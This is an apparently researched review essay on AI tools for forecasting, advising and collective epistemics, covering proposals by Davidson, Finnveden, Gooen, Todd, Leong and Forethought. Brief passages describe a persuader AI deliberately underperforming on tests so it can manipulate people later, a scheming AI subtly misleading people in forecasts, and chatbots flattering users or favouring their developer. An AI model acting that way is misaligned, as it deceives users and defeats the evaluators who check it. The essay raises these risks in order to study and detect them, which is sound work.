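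Davidson expects the persuader to learn to use asymmetric techniques when it is arguing for something true, because the detector will identify them as such, and to try to imitate them when it is arguing for something false. So a lot depends on whether the detector's ability to spot fakes stays ahead of the persuader's ability to produce them, which the method doesn't guarantee.

Davidson doubts that the method would work for AI far more intelligent than people. It would also miss some kinds of manipulation, such as never saying anything good about a group the AI wants to undermine. A persuader planning to manipulate people later could deliberately perform badly in the tests. He thinks the benefits could be fairly large or close to nothing, and wants experiments to find out. He thanks Shulman for many of the ideas, so Finnveden's recommendation doesn't add much independent support.

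In the comments on Davidson's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, asked whether the method would work for philosophy, where nobody has a list of answers known to be right. Finnveden replied that people could find habits of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and apply them to questions without known answers. Dai thought this might help but suspected that philosophy involves a partly different kind of thinking. The philosophical projects on Finnveden's January list also rely on these habits carrying over, and there is little evidence so far on whether they do.

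Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the research might do more harm than good. Fraudsters and autocrats could use any powerful technique it uncovered, and it may be impossible to teach the public to resist a technique without revealing it. Davidson lists leaks as a risk, but his safeguards mostly concern the AI rather than the people who read the results.

### What the August essay adds

In Forethought's August essay, Finnveden separates AI that produces knowledge from AI that communicates it. An AI doing original research needs methods that outsiders can inspect, and its owners shouldn't censor the results. Institutions with different political loyalties could each train a truth-seeking AI and compare the answers to see whether they agree.

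For AI that talks to the public, Finnveden wants independent evaluators to report what share of its statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They would also check whether it contradicts itself with different audiences, or becomes evasive on topics where its developer has a commercial interest. In another test, people would discuss a subject with the AI and then answer questions about a related one. If talking to the AI systematically made their answers worse, it might be misleading them even if everything it said was true. This test would help detect the selective use of true statements, which the standard in *Truthful AI* allows.

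Finnveden also wants AI to be good at "asymmetric persuasion", meaning it should persuade people of true things much more easily than of anything else. He cites a test in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at arguing for the truth. He is more cautious about laws than he was in January. He writes that a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI might help if judges applied it reasonably, but could become a tool for pushing political agendas.

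Most of the essay is about technical work. Finnveden attributes this to how he came to write it, not to a belief that the social side matters less. He chose six projects, partly because he expected them to stay useful as computing power grows.

| Project | Finnveden's reason |
|---|---|
| Forecasting benchmarks | They motivate developers and show decision-makers what AI can do |
| Automatic writing and resolution of forecasting questions | Researchers get large numbers of questions for testing and training |
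| Past-casting | Researchers can test methods for long-range forecasts |
| Forecasting efforts inside AI companies | Staff there will make important decisions and have the best models |
| Scalable oversight and related research | People can draw out and check what a model knows |
| Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | People, as well as AI systems, need to reach the right answer |

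He would eventually like AI forecasters to advise governments too, but guesses that it is easier to improve them elsewhere first. He is unsure whether a forecasting benchmark would impress anybody. Judgmental forecasting by people never became widespread, but he expects AI forecasting to be more widely adopted because developers already measure AI systems with numbers.

Finnveden imagines automating forecasting questions by having one AI write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another forecast the answers, and a third read the paper and decide which forecasts were right. His main worry in 2024 was that models weren't good enough yet. FutureSearch's system has since written 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. The company estimates that about 96% of the questions were clear and verifiable, and that about 95% of the resolutions were correct.

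A 5% error rate in resolving questions can distort scores considerably. A forecaster who always gives 90% to whatever actually happens should have an average Brier score of 0.01, but she scores 0.81 on each wrongly resolved question, which raises her average to 0.05. Since every forecaster answers the same questions, the errors probably distort the scores more than the rankings.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to make up to three training questions from each past news article. It uses a news archive with reliable dates because search engines can leak later information. Questions made from news can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found a question in an earlier data set that asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody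 would have asked that beforehand, so the specific detail hints that it happened.

Automatic questions help most with short-range forecasts. For events one to twelve months away, Finnveden expects too little data for a model to develop reliable instincts, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work well. For events more than a year away, he expects almost nothing to train on except human feedback. He therefore wants people to be able to understand the lessons from medium-range forecasts, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, so that they can judge whether those lessons still apply to longer-range ones.

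The experiments on arguments would test people as well as AI. Researchers can train a model without recent news, but people already know it, so the human participants need questions about events that haven't happened yet. That makes the work slow, which Finnveden takes as a reason to begin soon. He wants to include political questions, such as what would follow from a particular US deal with China over AI, and technical ones, such as whether a piece of code contains a hidden flaw. In some trials the AI would try to give good advice, and in others a team would make it as subtly misleading as possible. If people advised by the misleading AI made terrible forecasts, Finnveden says we should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead us about long-range questions.

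## Lists centred on AI advisers: Ozzie Gooen, Benjamin Todd and the "wise AI" projects

Finnveden treats writing forecasting questions, answering them and checking the answers as tasks that people could automate separately. In his 2024 essay *My Current Claims and Cruxes*, Gooen proposes combining these tasks and most of an analyst's other work in one system. He calls this an LLM-based epistemic process, meaning a repeatable way of investigating uncertain questions in which large language models (LLMs) do most or all of the work. People might do 90% of the work in an early version, and less as the models improve.

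### How Gooen's system would handle a question

Suppose a transport minister wants to know whether a contractor will open a new bridge by the end of 2028. (The example and its numbers are made up, but the steps are Gooen's.) The system first turns this into questions it can score later, perhaps one for each company bidding for the job. It then collects tender documents, planning records and news about the bidders' earlier projects. Reading everything would take a lot of computing power, so one component estimates which sources would improve the forecast most. Gooen thinks AI could learn to do this by trial and error, because researchers can measure how much each extra source improves accuracy.

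The system stores what it learns in a "world model", a collection of assumptions about people, organisations and how things usually go, many with probabilities attached. It might record that 30% of similar bridges open on time, or that one bidder often has disputes with its subcontractors. A world model could also contain computer programs, or a ten-page forecast for a region over the next decade. The system would then use the same world model to help with later questions about tunnels or hospitals.

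Some of what the minister needs to know isn't written down, so Gooen wants the system to run its own surveys and approach experts, with payment if necessary. In this case, it might email an engineer who worked on a bidder's last bridge.

The system then makes several rough calculations and combines them. One might multiply the chances of finishing each stage on time: 80% for the permits, 70% for the foundations if the permits are on time, and 90% for the deck if both earlier stages are on time. This gives $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50$. Another might use the share of similar bridges that open on time, which is 30%. A simple average of the two is 40%.

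Finally, the system presents the forecast. The minister might get a chart comparing the bidders, and an email if a strike changes the forecast. Gooen wants tests of whether readers interpret the output correctly, since many people misunderstand basic statistics. He also expects some users to stop reading the analysis. In one of his examples, a system orders vitamin D supplements for someone without showing them the research.

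A commenter on the essay doubted that this would work for decisions that call for a new idea. He imagined a foreign government that has refused for twenty years to sign an agreement with the United States. A forecaster might reasonably give the agreement a 10% chance of passing within a year. Then a new ambassador does something nobody has attempted, meeting every member of parliament in person, and the government signs. Gooen replied that current forecasting systems are useful even though they mostly don't invent options, and that AI could take over a lot of more routine strategic work. To help settle this, the commenter proposed giving forecasters a mix of options from AI and from people and seeing which they rate higher.

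The other difficulty is cost, because all of this needs a lot of *scaffolding*, the software around a language model that makes it useful for a particular job. Gooen doubted that anyone would build excellent scaffolding to win a forecasting prize of less than $50,000. AI companies might also build the same functions into their models, making the scaffolding redundant. He thought the most likely way for nonprofit projects in this area to fail was by having no effect. He was less worried about harm, partly because developers could use their own tools to decide when to stop.

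### A standard system as benchmark and judge

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, Gooen suggests having one standard, unchanging system answer both sets, with the same data and at the same time as the forecasters, and measuring how far each forecaster beats it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Brier score of standard system} - \text{Brier score of forecaster}$$

Suppose one forecaster scores 0.15 on the first set, where the standard system scores 0.16, and another scores 0.20 on the second, where the standard system scores 0.24. The gains are 0.01 and 0.04, so the forecaster with the worse raw score looks better. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because the standard system may already have been close to the best possible score on the first set, leaving little room to improve.

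A benchmark that never changes also goes out of date. Gooen's example is that GPT-4 might make a decent guess in 2024 about American GDP in 2025, but would probably do worse in 2030 on GDP in 2031, even with web search. He suggests correcting scores for the model's age. Even a fairly weak standard system could be useful. When he wrote, questions on the prediction market site Manifold opened at 50%, and a cheap forecast from such a system would have been a better starting point.

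Gooen would use the same kind of system to settle subjective questions. People are reluctant to bet on whether others will generally consider a project a failure in 2026, because the answer depends on the quirks of whoever judges it. They could instead bet on the answer a named system will give, averaged over twenty runs. Forecasters could give the system imaginary news beforehand to see how it would answer.

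That makes the judge's verdicts more predictable but doesn't make them correct. A forecaster who knows that the system overrates well-publicised projects should bet on the inflated verdict. Anyone with enough money at stake could also publish favourable articles for the system to find. In a later outline, Gooen asks for judging systems that outsiders can audit, with checks on how sensitive the verdict is to small changes. These would help more with planted articles than with forecasters betting on the system's errors.

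### Auditors and strategists

Gooen has also written a short list of ideas he is excited about, which starts with AI auditors for critical organisations such as AI developers, policy groups and company management. An auditor could look for corruption, illegal uses of data or dangerous procedures. If the technology works, it could protect privacy better than a human inspector, because an AI could read all of a company's internal messages, report only whether staff had skipped a required safety test, and then delete everything else. Gooen thinks auditors may be crucial to get right but would be difficult to do well.

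The next entry is AI strategists that would advise people on what to do about AI safety. He thinks Anthropic, and perhaps Google DeepMind, might adopt a good auditor or strategist internally. Other entries include companies that automate parts of civilian government, such as choosing contractors, and experiments in which AIs negotiate on people's behalf.

An auditor seems much easier to test than a strategist. Researchers could plant fake violations in a company's records and count how many the auditor finds, but they might need years to learn whether a strategist's advice was right, and might never find out.

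### Todd's organisations that improve with AI

Todd is more concerned with who would run such a system. He credits the idea to Carl Shulman and first published his essay on his Substack newsletter. In the 80,000 Hours version, he proposes organisations that use AI to make forecasts and give advice. They would eventually work on questions like how likely a particular AI system is to be misaligned (to not have the goals its developers intended), possibly while a century of technological progress happens in under five years.

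They would start with ordinary problems, perhaps in finance, to earn money and credibility. A founder could work inside a hedge fund or an AI company, or start a consultancy that undercuts the big three. Unlike a normal startup, the organisation would also prepare for a crisis. For example, it could give political leaders a free version, so that they are already using it for other things when they suddenly have to make a huge decision about AI regulation.

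Todd says he has no fleshed-out proposal and points out several tensions. Working closely with an AI company gives an organisation access to the best models but makes it less independent. A product built around today's models may be obsolete when the next ones arrive. Some projects could speed up AI development in general, and he thinks finding out when existing models' answers are truthful is less risky than developing new kinds of models optimised for forecasting.

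It is also unclear how well success in finance would carry over. A trading firm gets quick feedback on thousands of similar decisions and has good reason to keep its methods secret. A government deciding whether to allow a new AI system is making a nearly one-off decision and would want to see how the adviser reached its answer.

Gooen is less optimistic about the market. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025), he argues that few people care about high-quality intellectual work. As an illustration, he suggests that a company with 20% better overall strategy might increase its profits by only 0.5%. He thinks bad decisions more often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness than from a lack of good advice.

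Gooen's own institute, QURI, is a small piece of evidence. On 19 June 2026 he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would stop research and new software development, and that he was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. His reasons included limited computing budgets and concern about short timelines. Asked why he hadn't turned QURI's estimation tools into a company, he replied that the market was small, that reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing the product, and that he mainly wanted to help altruistic researchers. He added that two funding programmes interested in this kind of work had closed fairly quickly. QURI had very few staff, but it had roughly the skills Todd was looking for, apart from a co-founder to handle the business side.

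### Leong's "wise AI" projects

Leong posted his list on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2025. He doesn't define wisdom there, and says it can mean many things. In his earlier prize-winning essay, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, he deliberately takes a broad view of wisdom. His example is a coalition of AI safety groups that plans well, coordinates well and persuades people without manipulating them.

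Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe wisdom more specifically, as a set of strategies for problems that analytic techniques can't solve. Some are rules of thumb, and others, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge or considering another person's perspective, help a person judge which rule fits the situation. They think AI is particularly weak at the second kind.

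The minister's bridge shows how this differs from aiming at accurate facts. A forecasting system only has to give a well-founded probability, such as 40%, that the bridge will open in 2028. A wise adviser might ask why it has to open then and whether the real reason is an election, or suggest improving the ferry. Nobody can score that suggestion against what happened in 2028, because its value depends on what the minister ought to want and on what would have happened otherwise.

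Many of Leong's projects are meant to build up a research field. He wants people to review earlier work on artificial wisdom, compare how different cultures understand wisdom, and work out which kinds matter most. His theoretical questions include whether being wise is mostly a matter of not being foolish, and whether a wise adviser could make a reckless person responsible. The practical projects include:

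- a decision checker that tries to catch terrible decisions before anyone acts on them
- a bot that warns users about social media posts they are likely to regret by their own standards
- a tool that finds the main reasons two groups disagree, which Leong thinks is much easier than finding out who is right
- a group that uses AI to analyse important strategic questions
- suggestions for improving model specs, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave

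He would also like people to try training wise advisers or relying on AI advice, and to keep a journal of how it goes. At this stage he prefers an informal journal to a little more experimental data, because it might reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. A journal seems a reasonable way to find problems, but we can't learn much from one about whether the advice was good, because someone who has come to rely on an adviser is poorly placed to notice its mistakes.

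In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong favours training by imitation. A lab would choose people it considers wise and train a separate model on demonstrations from each of them. This method doesn't need an answer key, but the lab still has to judge who is wise before training begins.

Leong argues that wise AI would be safer to pursue than more intelligent AI. He thinks reckless developers are less likely to want it and less able to build it, and that if they did get it, they might realise how foolish they had been. He admits that they might equally ignore it. On the page for his series *Wise AI Wednesdays*, he says he is most interested in AI advisers that leave action to people.

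### Testing and trusting an adviser

Gooen would like AI to answer questions such as which public companies should fire their chief executives. A reader called Sanjay objected that the answers are hard to test, so people may never trust them enough to use them. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult but thought people should be just as suspicious of human experts, most of whom would refuse to be tested.

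He also suggested minimum requirements for an adviser. It should forecast in many fields about as well as people on the forecasting site Metaculus who spend ten hours on each question. It should rarely invent facts or contradict itself, and it should flag claims that the user might dispute. Other AI systems should have tried hard to find its faults, and users should be able to see any conflicts of interest. Researchers could also test whether it predicts what particular experts would conclude after careful thought, or how well it plays strategy games such as *Civilization V*.

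Some of these tests give results immediately. If the system gives the bridge a 45% chance of opening by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance by the end of 2028, it has already made a mistake. But the tests are better at ruling out bad advisers than at identifying good ones, because an adviser could pass them all and still give bad strategic advice. People write forecasting questions about things they can later check, and a system that predicts experts' judgments well will repeat the mistakes experts share.

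Leong has less of an answer. In his list, he asks how anyone could evaluate an AI for wisdom, and whether that is possible. He concedes that intelligence is easier to train because developers can use problems with known solutions, but he thinks such problems can also help with wisdom if used carefully.

The opposite worry is that people will trust AI advisers too much. Gooen expects trust to grow gradually, roughly in line with the systems' trustworthiness, as people learn when to rely on them. He compares this to leaving computer design to electrical engineers, but people soon notice when a computer stops working, while bad strategic advice may look fine for years. Gooen himself thinks that today's most popular intellectuals are better at marketing than at analysis, so trust in human advisers evidently doesn't follow accuracy very closely. He does say that overconfident delegation deserves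 careful study, and he claims only that the smarter users will trust these systems as far as the tests justify.

Todd's plan could make this worse, because it would have leaders use a tool before a crisis. A minister who has had two years of good budget forecasts from the tool may trust it on AI policy, where it has no record.

*Tentatively against making AIs wise*, another prize-winning essay, concludes that developers should wait before making AIs wise. It recommends starting with systems that are smart but not wise, whose explicit reasoning people can check step by step, and relying on our own moral intuitions for the rest. Leong commented that he held the exact opposite position.

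## Forethought's lists of 2025 and 2026

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) also ask which kinds of AI should come first. They want tools that reduce existential risks (human extinction and other catastrophes humanity could never recover from) to arrive before the AI capabilities that create those risks. Forethought, where Lizka Vaintrob works, published the essay on 14 March 2025.

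They name nine applications in three clusters. The epistemic cluster contains:

- forecasting tools, especially for new technologies and their strategic effects, which might also bring rival parties' expectations closer together if both sides trusted the tool's record
- AI for "collective epistemics", which would check facts or evaluate how truthful other AI systems are
- AI for philosophy, which would help people reflect on moral questions, or work on the questions itself, so that humanity avoids subtle but catastrophic moral errors

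The coordination cluster covers automated negotiation, treaty verification and monitoring that protects privacy. The risk-targeted cluster covers AI safety research, information security and the detection of dangerous pathogens. The idea is that people have to see a danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that the most important applications fall into these clusters, but they don't rank the nine applications.

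### Speeding up a chosen application

Companies will eventually build most useful applications, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect deliberate effort to bring one forward by decades. It might bring an obviously profitable product forward by a few weeks or months, and one with less money behind it perhaps by years. Even a month could matter if AI is improving quickly. In a podcast discussion of the essay, Vaintrob imagines negotiators getting a much better treaty-drafting tool a month sooner. A team can also speed up a helpful application without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one usually requires many parties to hold back.

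Vaintrob uses forecasting to explain the approach. As a separate hypothetical example, suppose a team wants government officials to have a good AI forecaster a year earlier than they otherwise would. It could start by collecting dated records of events for tests like Finnveden's past-casting. To make leaks less likely, Vaintrob suggests using obscure events, such as developments in a small city that few people write about. However, skill at predicting a city council's decisions may not carry over to predicting AI policy.

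The team then needs a way to grade the tool. Brier scores would measure its accuracy, but officials also need to understand the forecasts. Vaintrob would like a benchmark for how much better informed people are after using an AI tool, so the team might test whether officials make better forecasts of their own after reading the tool's. With a good grading scheme, developers can train the tool automatically and other companies can compete for better scores.

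Scaffolding comes next, such as software that searches for evidence and combines several forecasts. Vaintrob cites a study by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that improvements built around an existing model often helped as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the computing power. Because scaffolding becomes outdated quickly, Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favours high-quality datasets over scaffolding built for a particular model.

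Finally, the team has to find users. Before the tool is very good, the team could build a simple interface, meet a ministry's privacy requirements and establish a trusted brand. A funder could help by promising to pay once enough people use the tool. The team might also persuade an AI company to set aside computing power for forecasting, which would matter more once AI does most of the research.

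This work might still achieve little, because investors could leave a field when charitable money arrives, and a new general model could overtake a specialised tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that a temporary lead is valuable if it comes at a critical time, and that early tools can help people build later ones. They suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and expect that more than half eventually should. They give reasons for a large shift but no calculation to support these figures.

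### Five tools for collective epistemics

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) expands one of the nine applications, collective epistemics, into five products. Forethought dates the piece 25 December 2025, although it announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum only on 6 February 2026. One of its mock-ups shows an article that blames data centres for a water crisis, which makes a convenient example for all five. (The details below, apart from the first correction, are made up.)

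*Community Notes for everything*, a name also used in the earlier hackathon brief, would show readers a small card on a web page, for example one explaining that farming contaminated the water. One AI system writes the note and a longer report with sources. Another predicts whether a large consensus of readers would find the note helpful, and if so, the browser displays it. On X, human raters must still approve notes written by bots. Here the prediction would let a note appear sooner, and readers' ratings would be used to correct the predictor. Since the prediction depends on who is likely to read the page, a site whose readers all share a false belief might never get a note correcting it.

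*Rhetoric highlighting* deals with smaller faults. It subtly underlines a sentence that calls the data centres "vampires", and another that cites a study of a different region. The system splits the text into explicit and implied claims, fetches the relevant passages from cited works, and checks for fallacies, loaded language and misquotation. It then has to filter out minor faults, because a page full of underlining would be useless. Writers could run the same tool on a draft.

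*Reliability tracking* lets the reader look up a campaigner quoted in the article. She sees separate ratings for his factual claims, predictions and promises, with a warning if his record is bad. The system collects his past statements and checks a sample against primary sources or later events. If he said data centres would "ruin" the town, it would average over the plausible meanings of "ruin". Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. That would make the ratings more acceptable, but each political camp might then get ratings that favour its own side.

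The reader might also ask about the water crisis using a chatbot whose developer owns data centres. *Epistemic virtue evals* would give her, or more likely a journalist she reads, a public ranking of AI systems. Evaluators could ask a model to judge two cases that are identical except that the companies' names are swapped, and check whether it favours its developer. They could also vary the user's apparent opinions to test for flattery, and score the model's probabilities against outcomes. In "pedantic mode", the chatbot would avoid statements that are even ambiguously false or misleading. A system would test this by extracting and checking every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to an answer. Forethought suggests changing the tests from time to time so that developers don't just train models to pass them.

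*Provenance tracing* would let the reader tap the claim about data centres and follow it from the article to a press release, a report and finally the original water measurements. The system has to break documents into single claims, follow their citations, guess at missing ones, and detect sources that only cite each other. It would treat an AI answer without sources as weak evidence, which might encourage companies to build systems that cite them. Forethought warns that errors could accumulate along the chain. If the system gets each link right 95% of the time, it gets a whole four-link chain right only about 81% of the time.

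Forethought's rough cost estimates favour doing the work once for many readers:

| Task | Assumed work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a post needs a note, and writing it | 1,000 tokens (word fragments) | $0.01 to $0.10 |
| Highlighting an hour's reading for one person | 600 sentences, 5 model calls each, 1,000 tokens per call | At least $1, perhaps hundreds |
| Rating one public figure | Hundreds to tens of thousands of claims | Cents to hundreds of dollars |

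A ten-cent note on a post with 10,000 readers costs a thousandth of a cent per reader. Getting people to use the tools looks harder. Forethought acknowledges that they are most valuable when many people have them, and that most people won't look for them. Mako yass, commenting on *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026), the forum announcement by Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Oliver Sourbut, objected that hardly any browser extensions become popular. The one exception he had found was ad blockers, which about 30% of internet users have. He added that people had already built tools for annotating the whole web many times. Another commenter suggested putting the tools inside AI assistants instead. Forethought also mentions building them into social media platforms, or selling them to experts, which could help other people much as weather satellites improve forecasts for those who never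 look at satellite data.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* prioritizes some areas over others but doesn't specify what to build. Vaintrob says that AI for medicine and tutoring would probably do good too, but she left them out to concentrate on existential risks. The sketches, by contrast, are specific enough for a programmer to start work, for example on a button that checks whether a paper supports the sentence citing it. More detail also means more to get wrong, and Forethought's short summary, *AI tools for collective epistemics*, calls the five technologies "(overly-)specific". Some of the suggested first steps also fit poorly with the earlier advice to do work that lasts. For example, a better prompt for a note-writing bot may be obsolete when the next model comes out, while a good test for flattery could be useful for years.

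Forecasting isn't among the five because another part of the series covers it. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) gives an overview of nineteen technologies, including "ambient superforecasting", which would make getting an answer about the future as easy as using a search engine. AI for philosophy has no sketch of its own.

### Would honesty become the better policy?

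Forethought expects the five tools to help mostly by changing what people say in public, rather than by helping individual readers. It describes two equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. People investigate and punish lies when they are rare, which keeps them rare, but when lies are common nobody bothers to punish any particular one, so lying remains worthwhile. Forethought thinks a more honest society would notice catastrophic risks sooner and make it harder for anyone to gain power by manipulating people.

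Suppose a politician is considering a misleading claim that would gain her 10 points of support if nobody exposed it. If somebody did, she would gain nothing and lose $c$ points. With a probability $p$ of exposure, she should expect the claim to be worth

$$10(1-p) - cp,$$

compared with 0 for an honest statement. In an honest society $c$ might be 30, and the claim pays only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. In a dishonest one $c$ might be 2, and it pays unless the chance is above about 83%. So a tool that exposed 40% of misleading claims could help to keep an honest society honest, but do very little for a dishonest one. This supports Forethought's view that it is important to have good tools early, while new technology is still changing how people communicate. It also suggests that a society where lies are already common needs more than better detection.

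The argument fails if the politician's audience doesn't care ($c=0$). She can then expect to gain from the misleading claim unless exposure is certain, and if her supporters go on believing it, she keeps all 10 points. *Politicians' misinformation, its correction and partisanship in Italy* reports survey experiments in which corrections generally made people less likely to agree with false statements, but people were more likely to resist a correction when they liked the politician.

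False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If the tool exposes 40% of misleading claims but wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, the politician in the honest society loses 6 points on average whether her statement is misleading or honest, so she no longer has a reason to prefer honesty. Forethought points out that people with bad ratings would also have a motive to attack the tool or set up a rival.

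*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) describes a model in which better detection leads to more lying. Its example is a politician who always wants war. Suppose that 30 of every 100 possible wars would be good for voters. Voters know how often he lies, and they will support a war if his claim that it is good is at least 50% likely to be true. Without fact-checking, he can call all 30 good wars and 30 bad ones good, and get 60 wars. If fact-checkers catch 40% of his lies, he can lie about 50 bad wars. They catch 20 of these lies, and he still gets 60 wars. Voters gain nothing until the fact-checkers catch more than about 57% of lies, because by then he is already lying about all 70 bad wars and can't make up for the caught lies by telling more.

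If caught, this politician loses only the chance to deceive voters on that occasion, so Min and Ederer leave out the penalty that Forethought's argument depends on. In their main model, they also assume that he can commit in advance to a particular rate of lying. When Zeeshan Samad tested the prediction in an experiment, people did not lie more under fact-checking, which he thinks may be because they dislike lying. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* presents another model, in which better detection increases lying when the detector catches few lies but reduces lying when it catches more.

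The politician could also say something too vague to check. If that gains her 4 points, she does better than she would by being honest or by making a misleading claim with a 40% chance of exposure in the honest society. Some speakers in the model from *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) also make vague claims that nobody inspects.

Real politicians seem to do this as well. For *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026), Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had recently said something false, and Pagella Politica published a fact-check and tagged the politician on Twitter. The checked politicians then made fewer false statements, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight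 weeks. But they didn't make more correct statements. They said less overall, and a larger share of what they said was impossible to verify.

This is encouraging evidence that exposure deters falsehoods, though only ten of the 55 politicians received a fact-check. All 55 knew they might get one, so Mattozzi and colleagues could measure the effect of a particular fact-check but not the effect of having fact-checkers at all. Forethought's tools would check everyone all the time. They might also make vagueness less attractive, since reliability tracking would score vague claims and rhetoric highlighting would flag insinuation, but a politician could still avoid both by saying nothing.

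## Lists written for builders: the AI for Epistemics hackathon and the Future of Life Foundation fellowship

Cotton-Barratt had already proposed a simpler version of "Community Notes for everything" in *Hackathon categories*. He wrote this brief with Douglas and Goldhaber for a one-day hackathon hosted by Manifund and Elicit. The hackathon probably took place between 27 February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and Manifund's write-up of 14 March, because one entrant used that model.

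The brief has three categories. "Tools for thought" help people think through problems, and "tools for awareness" help them make sense of what they read online. "Epistemic evals" measure how careful and honest AI systems are, so that developers can improve their systems and the public can pressure developers who don't.

### Tools for thought

Chatbots tend to go easy on their users. Users can get harsher feedback by saying that an enemy wrote the piece, but many don't know this trick, and harsh criticism is unpleasant to read. *Honest Friend* would address both problems. One prompt asks for the most damaging criticisms of a draft. A second model then plays a sympathetic but frank friend, who makes sure the writer understands the criticisms and suggests what might help. In one variation, the models first discuss which criticisms really matter. That seems important, because a model told to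 find devastating flaws will probably find some in a good draft too.

*Crux Finder* is for two people who keep talking past each other. A crux is a belief that someone's conclusion depends on, so that if she changed her mind about it, she would change her conclusion as well. Suppose two councillors, Anna and Tom, disagree about closing the high street to cars. (The example is made up, but the steps come from the brief.)

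1. The AI interviews each of them privately. Anna says a closure would mean cleaner air and more shoppers, while Tom says it would ruin the shops.
2. It writes a summary of where their views differ.
3. It guesses at the reasons. Perhaps they expect different effects on trade, or perhaps Anna just cares less about trade than Tom does.
4. It considers whether each guess is plausible. Anna said she would oppose the closure if the shops lost a tenth of their customers, so the second guess looks weak.
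5. It combines the summary and the best guesses into a "Round 1 synthesis".
6. It goes back to each of them privately and asks what they think of the synthesis. Tom says he would happily try a closure for six months, but he has never seen the council reverse a temporary scheme.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 with this new information. The Round 2 synthesis says that the main disagreement is about whether the council would end a failed trial.

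Anna and Tom might now agree to a closure that ends automatically unless the council votes to renew it, even though they still disagree about the shops.

Cotton-Barratt, Douglas and Goldhaber wanted entrants to see whether the synthesis stops changing after the second or third round. But a stable synthesis could still be wrong, because people may get tired of correcting it or accept a flattering account of their own motives. A more convincing test would be to resolve the supposed crux and see whether anyone changes their mind. For instance, if Tom opposes the trial because it might never end, he should support it once he has a guarantee that it will.

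The brief also suggests having AI systems play both people, which is cheaper but may not be realistic. Another version would look for the crux in a public dispute, using only articles or social media posts. This is harder because public figures sometimes give reasons they don't believe, so the tool could analyse an argument that neither side really cares about.

Goldhaber's own suggestion in this category is "value of information" forecasting. An AI makes the forecasts, while people contribute opinions and facts it doesn't have. It scores each contribution when it updates its forecast, and gives extra credit later to those who pointed it towards what actually happened. Goldhaber doesn't give a formula, but one could use the improvement in the Brier score. Suppose the AI gives a bridge a 40% chance of opening on time, then lowers this to 25% when an engineer reports trouble with the foundations.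 If the bridge opens late, the engineer earns

$$0.40^2 - 0.25^2 \approx 0.10.$$

If it opens on time, she loses about 0.20. A second engineer who reported the same trouble would earn nothing, because the forecast wouldn't move again. This would encourage people to come forward quickly but give them little reason to confirm what somebody else has said.

### Tools for awareness

*Argument Parser* would set out what the writer of a persuasive or very technical text assumes, what evidence she gives and what she infers from it. Someone reading a political column might see that its case for a tax cut depends on an unstated assumption that companies will spend the money on wages. A good version would flag where the text doesn't make clear what the writer is assuming. A great one would also check the assumptions and detect when a word changes its meaning halfway through the argument. According to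 the brief, pasting a text into a strong model already does a fair amount of this, so a large part of the work is choosing useful categories and making the result easy to digest.

Goldhaber's *Factual Claim Identifier* is narrower. It would list the factual claims in an article, link each one to the passage it comes from, and perhaps check the claim. As an extension, several AI systems or experts could debate the claims that matter most to the article's argument. He also suggests running the tool on Wikipedia pages and comparing the results with the Talk pages, where editors argue about an article's content. That test would be easy to run, although editors don't notice every error.

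Like Forethought's later version, the hackathon's *Community Notes for Everything* needs an AI to predict how people would judge a note. The AI could learn this from successful notes on X, or a crowd of simulated raters with different biases could vote on each note. A simulated conservative only reflects a model's prediction of what conservatives find helpful, so if that prediction is wrong, adding more simulated conservatives won't correct the error.

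### Epistemic evals and "microlies"

For a sycophancy evaluation, an entrant would write several versions of the same question with different subtle hints about what the user thinks. A second model would rate from 0 to 10 how much a chatbot's answers vary, and a website would publish the ratings of all the public chatbots. One reason the brief gives against doing this is that it might just repeat existing research. Another is that somebody would have to decide how much each type of sycophancy should count.

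*Pedantry metrics* would measure how precisely true a chatbot's statements are. Cotton-Barratt, Douglas and Goldhaber think chatbots are only occasionally egregiously wrong, and more often a bit imprecise. They suggest measuring this imprecision in "microlies", where an unambiguous, blatant falsehood counts as one lie and smaller departures from the truth count as fractions of a lie. The evaluator splits an ambiguous statement into its possible claims, scores each one, and combines the scores.

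Suppose a chatbot says, "The new bus lane halved journey times." Here is how an evaluator might score this, with made-up numbers:

| Possible claim | Chance that a reader takes it this way | What happened | Score in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour bus journeys take half as long | 50% | They take 48% less time | 0.02 |
| Bus journeys take half as long at any time of day | 30% | They take 30% less time on average | 0.4 |
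| Car journeys take half as long too | 20% | Cars are no faster | 1 |

One way to combine the scores is to weight each by the chance that a reader takes the statement that way:

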